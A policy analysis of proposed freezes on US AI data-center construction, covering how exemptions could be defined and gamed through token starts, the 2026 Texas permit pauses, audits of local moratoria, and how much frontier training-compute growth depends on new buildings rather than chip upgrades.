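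Microsoft has one building running at Fairwater Wisconsin, in the village of Mount Pleasant, and expects to open another by early 2027. In May, crews were grading land for nine more, which account for 1,526 MW of the projected total in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026) reports that the village board had approved up to 15 data centers. That approval includes a building planned for 2033, one of six at Microsoft's International Drive site, according to Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data Center* entry.

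The projected total for Colossus 2 dates from August and may be too low. SpaceXAI is adding two campuses across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, according to Baxtel's *xAI*. The gas turbines that power Colossus 2 are also in Southaven, so a permit freeze in Mississippi could limit the data center in Tennessee. A freeze in Tennessee would not stop the new buildings in Southaven.

### What exactly would a freeze apply to?

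Lawmakers could apply a freeze, and any exemption from it, to one of five units:

- **The campus.** Everything on the site has the same status. This is simple, but one running building could protect everything planned beside it.
- **The building.** Officials assess each building separately, and can check many of them from satellite images. But buildings vary enormously in size. The second Fairwater Wisconsin building will have about 14 times as much IT power as one of the last six tents at Prometheus.
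- **The phase.** Buildings that the developer planned or financed together have the same status. The developer usually decides where one phase ends and the next begins.
- **The permit.** Each approval protects only the work it covers. Officials know what they have approved, but a building may have some of its permits and lack others.
- **The megawatt.** The site may use a fixed amount of power, however many buildings it has. This is closest to limiting computation, but someone has to measure the power.

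A freeze that exempts specific buildings can be hard to apply when a developer revises its plans. In October, Mount Pleasant's village planners backed a revised Microsoft plan with fewer buildings but more than 5.8 million square feet of space (Casey, 2026, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*). If a freeze had exempted the buildings in the earlier plan, officials would have had to decide whether their larger replacements were exempt too.

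### The federal bill's "connected sites"

The U.S. Senate text of the federal bill treats commonly controlled buildings on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" as one data center, so a developer can't stay below the 20 MW threshold by splitting a campus into small data centers. The grouping gives developers no advantage, because the bill exempts nothing.

That would change if Congress kept this definition and added an exemption for existing data centers. A campus with one running building would be an existing data center, and the developer could argue that every later building was part of it. The developer might even buy neighboring land and keep building. At Fairwater Wisconsin, the 369 MW now running could qualify all 2,263 MW for the exemption.

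A court might not accept this. The definition covers buildings that "are located" on the site, so the existing data center could include only what was there when the freeze began. But this reading would leave half-built structures in dispute. Congress could settle this by exempting existing data centers while banning their expansion. The broad definition would then hurt the developer, because any new building on the campus would expand an existing data center.

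The ownership test could also produce odd results. QTS built Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft as the tenant. Two more shells are under construction there for a tenant that Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* could not identify. If QTS owns all the buildings, they are one data center under the bill, even if the new tenant competes with Microsoft. But Vantage's buildings at Prometheus might count as part of Meta's data center only if Meta is their "operator", a term the bill does not define.

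It is also unclear how far "otherwise connected" extends. Stargate Frontier is 20 km from the original Abilene campus, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Oracle owns the chips at both sites, but the buildings have different developers. Epoch AI counts the sites as separate data centers because its rule of thumb is that buildings in one data center are less than 10 km apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the Fairwater sites as "directly connected to each other" through a dedicated network. Read literally, the bill could treat buildings in Wisconsin and Georgia as one data center.

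A court would probably reject that reading. Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and "contiguous" and "adjacent" both describe neighboring land. A shared power plant or private substation would be a more natural kind of connection. Congress could avoid the argument by listing the connections that count.

### An eight-building campus under each rule

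Consider a campus of eight buildings, each with 250 MW of facility power, for a total of 2,000 MW. On the day a freeze begins:

- Buildings 1 and 2 are running.
- Buildings 3 and 4 are in fit-out.
- Building 5 has foundations.
- Buildings 6, 7 and 8 are approved but untouched.

Suppose also that the county has approved a site plan for all eight buildings and issued building permits for the first six. The air permit covers the first four. The developer treats each pair of buildings as a phase. The utility can deliver 1,200 MW now and has agreed to supply all 2,000 MW later.

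| Unit | What qualifies for the exemption | Exempt capacity | Of which not yet running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | At least one building is running | 2,000 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Phase | At least one building in the pair has foundations | 1,500 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Building | It has foundations | 1,250 MW | 750 MW |
| Building | It has a finished shell | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |
| Building | It is running | 500 MW | 0 |
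| Permit | The site plan covers the building | 2,000 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Permit | The building has a building permit | 1,500 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Permit | The building has every permit it needs | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |
| Megawatt | Power the utility has agreed to supply | 2,000 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Megawatt | Power the utility can deliver now | 1,200 MW | 700 MW |
| Megawatt | Power capacity of the running buildings | 500 MW | 0 |

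The exempt capacity ranges from 500 MW to 2,000 MW. Since 500 MW is already running, the freeze could allow between 0 and 1,500 MW of new capacity. At about 370,000 chips per gigawatt, an estimate based on Abilene, that is a difference of roughly 555,000 chips on a single campus.

The size of the exemption also depends on the unit officials assess, even if the cut-off event stays the same. If foundations are the cut-off, the exemption covers 1,250 MW when officials assess each building but 1,500 MW when they assess pairs. If the developer had instead divided the campus into two phases of four buildings, the foundations of Building 5 would protect the whole second phase, and the exemption would cover the full 2,000 MW. A freeze that assesses campuses by phase therefore needs to use the phases set out in documents filed before anyone expected a freeze.

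The six real campuses show a similar spread. They have about 3.8 GW of IT power running. Adding the buildings already started brings the total to about 6.8 GW, not counting the two shells in Atlanta. Adding the graded land at Fairwater Wisconsin brings it to 8.3 GW. If a campus-wide exemption also covered Meta's expansion of Hyperion, the total would be about 11 GW, assuming that Meta's 5 GW refers to IT power.

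### Token starts

A token start is work that a developer does mainly to qualify for an exemption. If the cut-off were foundations, the developer of the eight-building campus could pour them for Buildings 6, 7 and 8 before the freeze began. At Epoch AI's cost estimates:

- 250 MW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 192 MW of IT power per building
- 0.192 GW × $12 billion ≈ $2.3 billion per building for the structure, land and utility works
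- 0.192 GW × $38 billion ≈ $7.3 billion per building including servers and networking

If foundations cost an illustrative 5% of the $2.3 billion, the developer would spend about $345 million on all three. This token start would cost less than 2% of the roughly $22 billion full cost of the 750 MW it protected. A developer might well spend that much even without a tenant for the buildings.

Requiring a finished shell would make token starts more expensive, but it wouldn't always make them slow. Meta began clearing land for five tents at Prometheus in June 2025, and one had a roof by mid-October. SpaceXAI began vertical construction of a building in Southaven in March 2026. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) projected that it would reach 450–500 MW in about five months. If Congress debated a freeze for half a year, the fastest builders could start and finish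 new shells in that time.

The size of such a rush would depend on how many sites were ready. According to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction by early November across existing and new sites. A cut-off date in the past, such as the day a bill was introduced, would remove the reward for later starts. But it would deny an exemption to developers who began for ordinary business reasons while Congress was debating.

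### Rules that limit token starts

A continuous-work rule ends an exemption if construction stops for too long. It would exclude a developer that poured foundations and left, but it could also exclude one that paused and still intended to build. Microsoft began preparing a separate Mount Pleasant site on County Highway H in September 2024 and obtained a permit for its generators that November. In January 2025 it paused work to review the design, and construction did not restart until November, according to Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data Center* entry for the site. Generator installation began in May 2026, and Microsoft now expects to finish the project in 2028. A six-month limit on breaks would have ended the project's exemption, while a 12-month limit would have preserved it.

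Lawmakers would also have to define what counts as work. If any activity counted, a developer could meet the requirement for years by keeping a small crew on site. A stricter rule could require a minimum amount of spending every quarter or set milestones, such as a completed frame within nine months. The tax-credit rules for wind and solar farms avoid some disputes over what counts by presuming continuous progress if the project finishes on time.

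Redesigns complicate the rule further. Epoch AI saw a concrete foundation for a third building at Fairwater Wisconsin in September 2025. By May 2026, crews had regraded the area planned for Buildings 3 to 11 for a new nine-building design. If the old foundation had qualified for an exemption, a freeze would need to specify whether the exemption passed to a building in the new design.

A completion deadline is easier to enforce. Suppose a freeze began on January 1, 2027, and exempted only buildings that would be running by the end of 2028. On Epoch AI's projections, Colossus 2, Prometheus and the eleven Fairwater Wisconsin buildings would finish in time. Hyperion would reach 1,117 MW just before the deadline, but the other 947 MW would come too late. Microsoft's International Drive building planned for 2033 would not qualify either, even if the company had poured its foundations in 2026.

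A deadline favors developers that can build quickly and generate their own power. Developers waiting for a utility to connect them could lose an exemption through delays they do not control, so lawmakers might allow extensions for late grid connections or equipment. But generous extensions would again let projects sit idle. A deadline could also speed up construction at first, since developers would rush to finish buildings they might otherwise delay.

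A cap on energized power limits what a developer can gain from a token start. If the eight-building campus could never use more than 1,250 MW, the developer could build all eight shells but run only five buildings' worth of equipment. It would have little reason to pour foundations for Buildings 6, 7 and 8 unless it expected the cap to rise. Under Maine's rejected exemption process, an approved data center similarly could not increase its power demand freely.

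The cap would have to include power generated on site. Colossus 2 has about 1.3 GW of on-site generating capacity and no grid supply, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, so a cap on grid power would not restrict it. Officials could require meters at each building and check the readings against outside observations. At Prometheus, infrared drone video from August suggested that about 139 MW of a plant's 200 MW of turbines was running. Four of the six tents beside it had warm roof vents, which closely matched the plant's output.

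Even a well-enforced power cap would still let computing capacity grow. Epoch AI's projections for Fairwater Wisconsin imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power in the first building and 2.4 million per gigawatt in the last nine, which will have newer chips. A developer with 750 MW of exempt but unused power capacity could therefore gain computing power by waiting for better chips, unless a completion deadline forced it to install chips sooner.

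## What have freezes stopped so far?

Local freezes have delayed very little construction. SemiAnalysis checked the affected projects one by one and estimated that about 2 GW had been delayed, compared with the 57–66 GW under construction. State freezes can affect much more construction. Texas stopped issuing permits for data centers' on-site power plants for eight weeks in the fall, and its next governor has promised a longer pause.

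### SemiAnalysis's audits of local freezes

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis counted roughly 20 GW of planned capacity in places with local restrictions. Barkin and colleagues report that 1.5 GW of it, or 7.5%, faced delays. An October update raised the delayed capacity to about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, or 11%, according to Tom's Hardware. All 2.3 GW was in three projects, and the update left out the permit pause in Texas. The delayed capacity equals about 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027.

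The other projects were unaffected because the freeze didn't cover their site or permit, or didn't coincide with their timeline. Many local freezes cover places where nobody had proposed a data center, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several. Independence County, Arkansas, froze data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply, without a specific proposal. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted its freeze after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior's rules don't apply. York County's freeze covers only unincorporated areas, so it would not stop a campus inside a town's limits.

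Some developers already hold the permit that officials have stopped issuing, or have other legal protection. Others won't need that permit until the freeze is over. A developer who expects a grid connection in 2029 may lose nothing if a county stops issuing building permits for six months in 2026.

Projects in this last group are safe only if the pauses end on schedule. Oldham County extended its pause indefinitely, and Groton replaced its moratorium with a ban. If many other places did the same, the audits would understate the delays.

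The audits also depend on a forecast that SemiAnalysis sells to cloud companies, chip makers and investors. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 5,000 facilities, but outsiders cannot easily check which projects it classed as delayed or the minimum delay it used. The model measures IT power, so if the audits use the same unit, 2.3 GW would be about 3 GW of facility power.

Whether a project is late depends on when it was expected to be finished, and investors disagree about those dates. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter called SemiAnalysis's forecast of 43 GW for 2027 too aggressive and suggested about 25 GW, which he described as a hunch. If that many projects missed their dates for other reasons, it would be hard to tell which delays a freeze had caused.

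A project-by-project audit also misses data centers that developers never propose because of a freeze. When a developer builds in another county instead, the freeze has kept a project out of the first county without reducing the country's computing capacity.

That makes the audits a poor guide to a national freeze. A developer could not avoid a national freeze by moving to another state, or wait for the federal bill's freeze to end, because the bill sets no end date. Existing permits would still protect projects under some national freezes, but not under the Sanders bill.

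### Why other counts are much higher

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, tracks local opposition to data centers. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found that opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The count for April to June was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

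Dollar values are hard to convert into gigawatts because some developers include the servers in a project's price and others give only the cost of the buildings. Epoch AI's cost estimates give a range for the first quarter:

- If the $130 billion includes servers: $130 billion ÷ $38 billion per gigawatt ≈ 3.4 GW of IT power, or 4.4 GW of facility power
- If it covers only buildings, land and utility works: $130 billion ÷ $12 billion per gigawatt ≈ 10.8 GW of IT power, or 14 GW of facility power

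Even the low figure is well above SemiAnalysis's 2.3 GW. Both counts can be right, because SemiAnalysis counted projects that a formal freeze would delay, while Data Center Watch includes projects that opponents stopped in any way, such as by persuading a county to refuse a rezoning request or a developer to withdraw. Most local freezes also came after the first quarter.

Data Center Watch and SemiAnalysis also treat speculative projects differently. If a county rejects a $2 billion proposal from a company with no tenant or power supply, Data Center Watch can count the full amount as blocked. SemiAnalysis may never have expected the project to open, in which case its forecast would not change. SemiAnalysis's forecast is better for estimating how much computing capacity the country will have, while Data Center Watch's count is better for judging how hard it has become to start a new project.

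Data Center Watch's total includes both blocked projects and delayed ones, which may still open. The $198 billion figure for the first half of the year is the sum of two quarterly totals, so it could be too high if projects delayed in both quarters were counted twice.

Fewer projects were disrupted in the second quarter than in the first, even though more places were adopting freezes. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that the number of freezes is a poor measure of the amount of construction that communities are stopping.

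### Texas: two pauses and an election

Texas was the first large market to freeze data centers statewide. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's electricity regulators and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit every data center seeking a grid connection. ERCOT could not approve new connections until the audit was complete.

Three days later, BloombergNEF estimated that the pause put 20% of the US pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). That figure includes projects that may not end up delayed, so it can't be compared directly with SemiAnalysis's estimate of what a freeze will actually delay. For example, a project at risk in August may not have needed a connection until 2028. BloombergNEF's analysts said the risk would grow the longer the pause lasted.

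Developers that planned to generate their own power could avoid the grid pause until September 21, when Governor Abbott ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air permits, to stop approving data-center projects. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, quotes the governor's letter, which said that "TCEQ will issue no permits sought by data center projects" until two audits were complete. One was ERCOT's, and the other was the Texas Water Development Board's review of water use.

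Texas regulators still issued some permits after Abbott's order. On October 19, two groups critical of the industry, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, published a list of 35 permitting actions that regulators had taken since the order, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*. A permitting action can be a step in a review, so not all 35 were necessarily approvals. Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, reports that the evidence included at least six new stormwater permits, which developers need before they can clear, grade or excavate a large site.

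The agency told Abbott the same day that it had paused permits for work "directly supporting data centers". A day later it said it had suspended the six stormwater permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and required applicants to submit paper forms for staff to review, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a Texas Tribune report carried by The Gilmer Mirror. The automated system had probably approved applications without anyone checking whether they were for data centers. A freeze on permits works only if officials can recognize the projects it covers, and applicants seeking to clear land do not have to say what will be built there.

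Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa. Ten days later, Abbott's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect nearby communities. TCEQ took this as its signal to resume, and the news became public on November 17.

TCEQ resumed permitting before the audit was finished. Abbott had asked about more than community impact, and ERCOT was not due to report its full findings until December 10. Regulators planned to discuss them on December 17. Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) accuses TCEQ of restarting without telling the public. TCEQ says it is following its normal review process under state and federal law.

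Within days the agency had approved 2.9 GW of gas plants for data centers, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). Cleanview, which checks the state's permit database daily, had seen no such approvals for almost two months. One of the new permits lets SpaceX install 35 mobile gas turbines, totaling about 750 MW, at a campus outside Brownsville.

The permit freeze seems to have delayed the largest projects very little. In August, the agency expected to issue the full power-plant permit for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County on December 15. Despite the freeze, it issued the permit on November 19, almost four weeks early. The freeze may have delayed smaller projects by up to eight weeks. The grid pause, which began earlier, has affected different developers.

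### What a longer Texas freeze could do

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and the legislature's regular session runs from January 12 to May 31. A permit freeze that began on Hinojosa's first day in office and ended with the session would last just over four months. If it continued until new laws took effect in late summer, it would last about seven months. If the legislature passed nothing, the next regular session would not begin until 2029, though the governor can call special sessions.

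Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to provide about 18 GW, or close to 30%, of the capacity that opens nationwide in 2028. They call a long permit freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. A delay of several months could push some of that capacity into 2029, but a developer with time to spare might still open in 2028.

Existing permits would reduce the effect. By mid-November, Texas had permitted 24 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers, but only about 3 GW of that was running or under construction. Thomas estimates that the state could approve another 6–10 GW before Hinojosa takes office. Developers would then hold permits for 30–34 GW of on-site power, well above the 18 GW of data centers that SemiAnalysis expects in Texas in 2028.

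Thomas notes that much of the permitted capacity is waiting for a developer or customer to go ahead, while some campuses with tenants still lack permits. A company could move its plans to a permitted site, but it would have to leave behind any buildings it had already started.

### Started projects that still need a permit

A permit freeze can stop a project that is well under construction, even if the freeze doesn't mention existing projects. Barkin and colleagues point out that a developer can't carry out work that needs an approval the state no longer issues.

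Three campuses in Texas were already permitted or under construction when the state froze permits in September. All three planned to generate their own power, but none had permission for all the generators it needed.

| Campus | Construction by mid-November | On-site power permitted before the freeze | Planned on-site power | Remaining permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, near Brownsville | Turbine installation under way | None | About 750 MW at first | Issued November 16 |
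| Stargate Frontier, Shackelford County | All ten buildings under way | 709 MW | 2,582 MW | Issued November 19 |
| Nexus Hubbard, south of Dallas | Well under way | About 490 MW | 1.6 GW | Pending |

Nexus Hubbard is the most exposed. Nexus Data Centers is building the campus for Anthropic, which has signed four leases. Google guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments, which helped Nexus get a $15 billion loan led by Morgan Stanley. But Nexus has told regulators that the power plant will not connect to any utility, and the only air permit covers less than a third of the planned capacity. Nexus has applied for a permit for up to 5.2 GW of turbines, which Thomas does not expect to arrive in time to avoid the risk of a new freeze.

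If Hinojosa froze air permits before Nexus received its second permit, the company could finish every building but run at most 31% of its planned capacity. At about 370,000 chips per gigawatt, the campus would have power for around 180,000 chips instead of 590,000. The real numbers would be somewhat lower, because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators.

Satellite images would show Nexus Hubbard as a campus under construction, and most trackers would count its full capacity that way. The 57–66 GW under construction nationwide therefore includes some capacity that a permit freeze could still stop. The amount depends on which approvals each site lacks, and no public tracker records that for the whole country.

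Some developers start building before they have a permit. Cleanview's satellite analysis shows that SpaceX began installing its Brownsville turbines before it had one. Environmental groups filed a complaint about this three days before the state issued the permit. SpaceX replied that federal law lets mobile turbines like these run for up to a year without a permit (Scott, 2026, *SpaceX Wins Texas Air Permit 24 Days Early*). If regulators accept that argument, a freeze on permits would not immediately stop a company that relies on mobile turbines.

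### New York and Oregon

Only one of the 51 projects with large power demands seeking a grid connection in New York is under construction, so the state's pause mostly delays plans, many of which would not have reached construction within a year anyway. It will be hard to tell what the pause has stopped until developers miss dates they could otherwise have met.

Oregon first froze data-center development on state land. On October 9 it also paused air and water-discharge permits for data centers until July 1, 2027. The permit pause could delay a project that already has land, grid power and a building permit but still needs an air permit for its backup generators. Both main candidates for governor supported a pause, so the November election was unlikely to shorten it.

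### Does an expected freeze speed up building?

Developers who expect a freeze have a reason to reach the cut-off before the freeze begins. The evidence that they do so is strongest for cheap, quick steps such as filing an application. In Seattle, developers of two projects applied just before the city's moratorium. Washington State's vesting rule applies early in the process, so an applicant there may need only a few weeks' warning to reach the cut-off. In Chatham County, Eco TIP West filed its site plan a few hours before the vote.

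Texas shows that officials can speed up permitting, too. Thomas describes SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to get permits and build before new rules take effect, and the state's outgoing administration has been approving permits quickly. But only an eighth of the on-site gas capacity that Texas has permitted is running or under construction, so a surge in permits is weak evidence that construction has surged.

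It is also hard to tell whether companies are building faster because of the coming freeze. SpaceX used mobile turbines and built quickly in Memphis long before Hinojosa's election. The companies are competing to train better models, which would give them a reason to hurry even without a proposed freeze.

The evidence from other industries is clearer. Wind and solar developers rushed to start projects before the July 2026 tax-credit deadline. Starting took little work, so the surge is weak evidence of how many projects they will finish.

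An earlier deadline produced a surge in finished projects. Wind farms had to be running by the end of 2012 to be sure of receiving an expiring tax credit. Developers installed about 13 GW that year, more than 8 GW of it in the last three months, but only about 1 GW in 2013. Much of the rush therefore consisted of projects that would otherwise have opened a little later.

Developers can still build after a tax credit expires, so an early start mainly changes the timing. But a project that starts just before a long freeze might not otherwise have been built during the freeze. In that case, all of its computing capacity would add to what the country would have had during that period.

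Landowners have responded similarly to expected restrictions. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, nests in old pines, and federal law could stop owners from logging where it lived. Lueck and Michael found that owners whose land was closer to known woodpeckers were more likely to cut their timber, and cut it when the trees were younger, which kept the land from becoming habitat that the law would protect.

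The comparison probably overstates how much data-center developers could rush. An owner who cuts trees a few years early needs little more than a logging crew, still sells the timber, and loses only some extra growth. A developer who starts a data center early must pay for a building that earns nothing until it has power, chips and a tenant.

### What limits a rush

Equipment is probably the tightest limit. Major makers of transformers and switchgear are already booked for years, so they would not produce many more units with six months' notice of a freeze. Companies could move equipment from later projects to those closest to completion, which would help those buildings open but would not increase the total supply. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also warn that the shortage could shift to chips.

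An approaching freeze could make financing harder to get. Nexus got its $15 billion loan with permits for less than a third of its planned power, but reports of that deal came in July, before Texas froze air permits. Lenders may now ask for more approvals in advance, or for a guarantee from a company as large as Google. An expected freeze could therefore speed up the richest companies while slowing smaller developers.

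The size of the rush would also depend on how far along a project must be to be exempt. If filing an application were enough, developers could file for almost every site they controlled. If foundations were required, developers could still make many token starts, mostly among the 40–49 GW that is permitted but not begun. Each start would cost more than an application, and developers would compete for the same construction crews.

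A cut-off at energization would leave builders much less room to finish projects before the freeze. Since fit-out takes about five months, a typical builder with six months' notice could open only buildings that already had a roof or would have one within about a month. Most of those belong to the 16–24 GW that is nearly complete and due in 2027. Extra shifts might let some of them open a few weeks or months earlier, if their power and chips arrived in time.

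## How fast is frontier compute growing, and how much of the growth needs new buildings?

The compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. About half of that growth came from using more power, which usually requires new buildings. The rest came mainly from more efficient chips and longer runs. Both could continue in existing buildings, unless a freeze also stopped owners from replacing chips.

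### The latest growth rates

Most public measurements of these trends come from one organization, Epoch AI. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, gives the fivefold rate, and Epoch AI puts the 90% confidence interval at 4–6×. The largest training run it knew of in mid-2026 was still the one for Grok 4, which SpaceXAI released in July 2025 after training it with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the trend had continued, the largest run would now be ten times that size. Companies may have trained models that large without disclosing the compute, so the fivefold rate is better established for earlier years than for 2026.

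The world's total AI computing capacity is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that total capacity had grown 2.6× in a year. Training runs could grow faster partly because the leading companies took a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's capacity, for example, tripled from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Once these companies use most of the world's AI chips, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production.

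The table collects Epoch AI's latest rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period or date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5× | Since 2020 | 4–6× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 | – |
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6× | Reported November 2026 | – |
| Compute at the largest single site | 3.3× | Since August 2024 | 2.3–5.1× |
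| IT power at the largest single site | 2.3× | Since mid-2024 | – |
| Power drawn by the largest training runs | 2.2× | Published August 2025 | 2.2–2.9× forecast |
| Operations per joule, leading AI chips | 1.4× | First published October 2024 | 1.26× for a broader set of chips |
| Length of the largest training runs | 1.4× | Since 2020 | 1.3–1.5× |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. The figure for training-run power is older, but Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) also describes that power as roughly doubling every year. The efficiency estimate is the oldest. It first appeared in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives the same rate. More recent data support it, since dividing the largest site's growth in compute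 by its growth in power gives 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4×.

Growth at the largest sites may have sped up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5× a year. The newer estimate is 3.3× a year, but its range includes 2.5×.

### What determines training compute

Four factors determine how much compute a training run uses:

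**training compute = power used × operations per joule × utilization × duration**

Suppose SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, for a single run. The power and chip figures below are Epoch AI's estimates for the site. The duration and utilization (the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves) are the values that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes for a future run. One watt is one joule of energy per second.

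- **Power:** 1,246 MW of IT power, or 1.246 × 10⁹ joules per second
- **Operations per joule:** chips equal to 1.475 million H100s have a peak speed of 2.9 × 10²¹ operations per second, or about 2.34 × 10¹² per joule
- **Utilization:** 30%
- **Duration:** 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds
- **Training compute:** the product of the four, about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations

That is about 15 times the compute of Grok 4. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, so a real training run would probably get only part of the site's capacity.

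Because the factors multiply, their growth rates do too. If power doubles and chips become 1.5 times as efficient, compute triples. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute splits as follows:

- More power: 2.2×
- Everything else: 5 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 2.3×
- More efficient chips and longer runs: 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2.0×
- Left over: 2.3 ÷ 2.0 ≈ 1.2×

Better utilization could explain part of the remainder. Epoch AI estimated that utilization rose about 1.1× a year, though this was based on only 22 models. The remainder could also be measurement error, since the rates cover different periods.

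We can compare the factors fairly by counting doublings. Fivefold annual growth in training compute is 2.3 doublings, and 2.2× growth in power is 1.1 doublings, so extra power accounts for about 49% of the total. If training compute grew 4× a year instead, the share would be 57%, and at 6× it would be 44%.

### What a freeze on new buildings would slow

A freeze on buildings directly limits only the first factor, power. The table shows how fast the largest runs could grow if their power supply stopped growing. It ignores changes in utilization and assumes that, where a freeze allows it, owners replace chips fast enough to keep up with the 1.4× trend.

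| What companies can add | While runs keep getting longer | Once runs stop getting longer |
|---|---|---|
| New buildings and better chips | 2.2 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 4.3× a year | 2.2 × 1.4 ≈ 3.1× a year |
| Better chips in existing buildings | 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2.0× a year | 1.4× a year |
| Neither | 1.4× a year | No growth |

The second column may apply soon. A company that starts a very long training run commits to methods and chips that will be outdated by the end, so beyond some length it does better to start later. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the largest runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. In a forecast made with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI expects run length to grow only 10–20% a year through 2030.

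A freeze could raise that limit slightly. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and that chips deliver 1.35× as much performance per dollar each year. If chips did not improve, the estimate would be about 11 months instead of nine.

The table underestimates growth under a freeze in one respect. Even if no new buildings opened, a company could give its largest training run more of the power it already had, by reassigning chips that serve users or by linking several sites.

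### Replacing chips in an existing building

A data center with 1 GW of facility power that opened with Nvidia's H100 chips can run about 570,000 of them. Each chip can draw 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment, which gives 1.75 kilowatts per chip. The count is approximate because the factor of 2.5 comes from a site with newer chips.

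If the owner replaced the site's chips with Blackwell chips like those at Abilene, the site would hold only about 370,000 chips but have 1.7 times as much compute as before. With the later chips projected for Shackelford County, it would have 3.7 times as much.

| Chips installed | Compute in 1 GW (H100-equivalents) | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 570,000 | 1× |
| Blackwell, as at Abilene | 950,000 | 1.7× |
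| Later chips, as projected for Shackelford County | 2.1 million | 3.7× |

Some large sites could gain a lot of compute by switching to chips that are already on sale. Abilene has about 25% more compute than New Carlisle, despite having less IT power (824 MW versus 1,037 MW). Amazon fills New Carlisle with its own Trainium chips. If New Carlisle had as much compute per megawatt as Abilene, its total would rise by 57%, from 818,000 to about 1.28 million H100-equivalents, without more power.

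Older buildings may need major work before they can house the new hardware. A rack with four H100 servers holds 32 chips and draws about 40 kilowatts. Nvidia's Blackwell racks hold 72 chips and need about 150 kilowatts each, including their share of the networking and other hardware around them. The refitted site would need roughly 5,000 racks instead of 18,000, but the owner would have to bring almost four times as much power to each one.

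The new racks also need liquid cooling. Coolant flows through metal plates to absorb the servers' heat, then transfers that heat to a separate stream of water that releases it outdoors, according to Ostrovsky. An air-cooled building would need new pipes, pumps and heat exchangers. If the work took five months, as Epoch AI assumes for fitting out a new shell, the Blackwells that replaced the H100s would have to run for another seven or eight months to make up for the lost computing. A site designed for liquid cooling would lose much less time.

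Chip supply is another limit. Refitting 1 GW with the later chips would take 2.1 million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 in TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, servers and networking cost about $20 billion per gigawatt of facility power. A national freeze might make chips easier to get, since companies would have fewer new US buildings to fill, though foreign buyers could take some of the chips.

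If the freeze also barred chip upgrades, the 1 GW site would stay at 570,000 H100-equivalents. The federal bill's ban on "upgrading" may have this effect. Such a ban would favor companies that had the newest chips when it began and give others a reason to replace theirs beforehand, which is much faster than constructing a building. A milder rule could allow new chips but forbid new cooling or electrical equipment. Sites built for liquid cooling could then still get most of the gains from new chips, while air-cooled sites would be limited to chips that suited their existing racks.

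Operations per second don't measure everything newer chips can do. In the year that total computing capacity grew 2.6×, Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents for users grew 4.6×.

### Training one model across several sites

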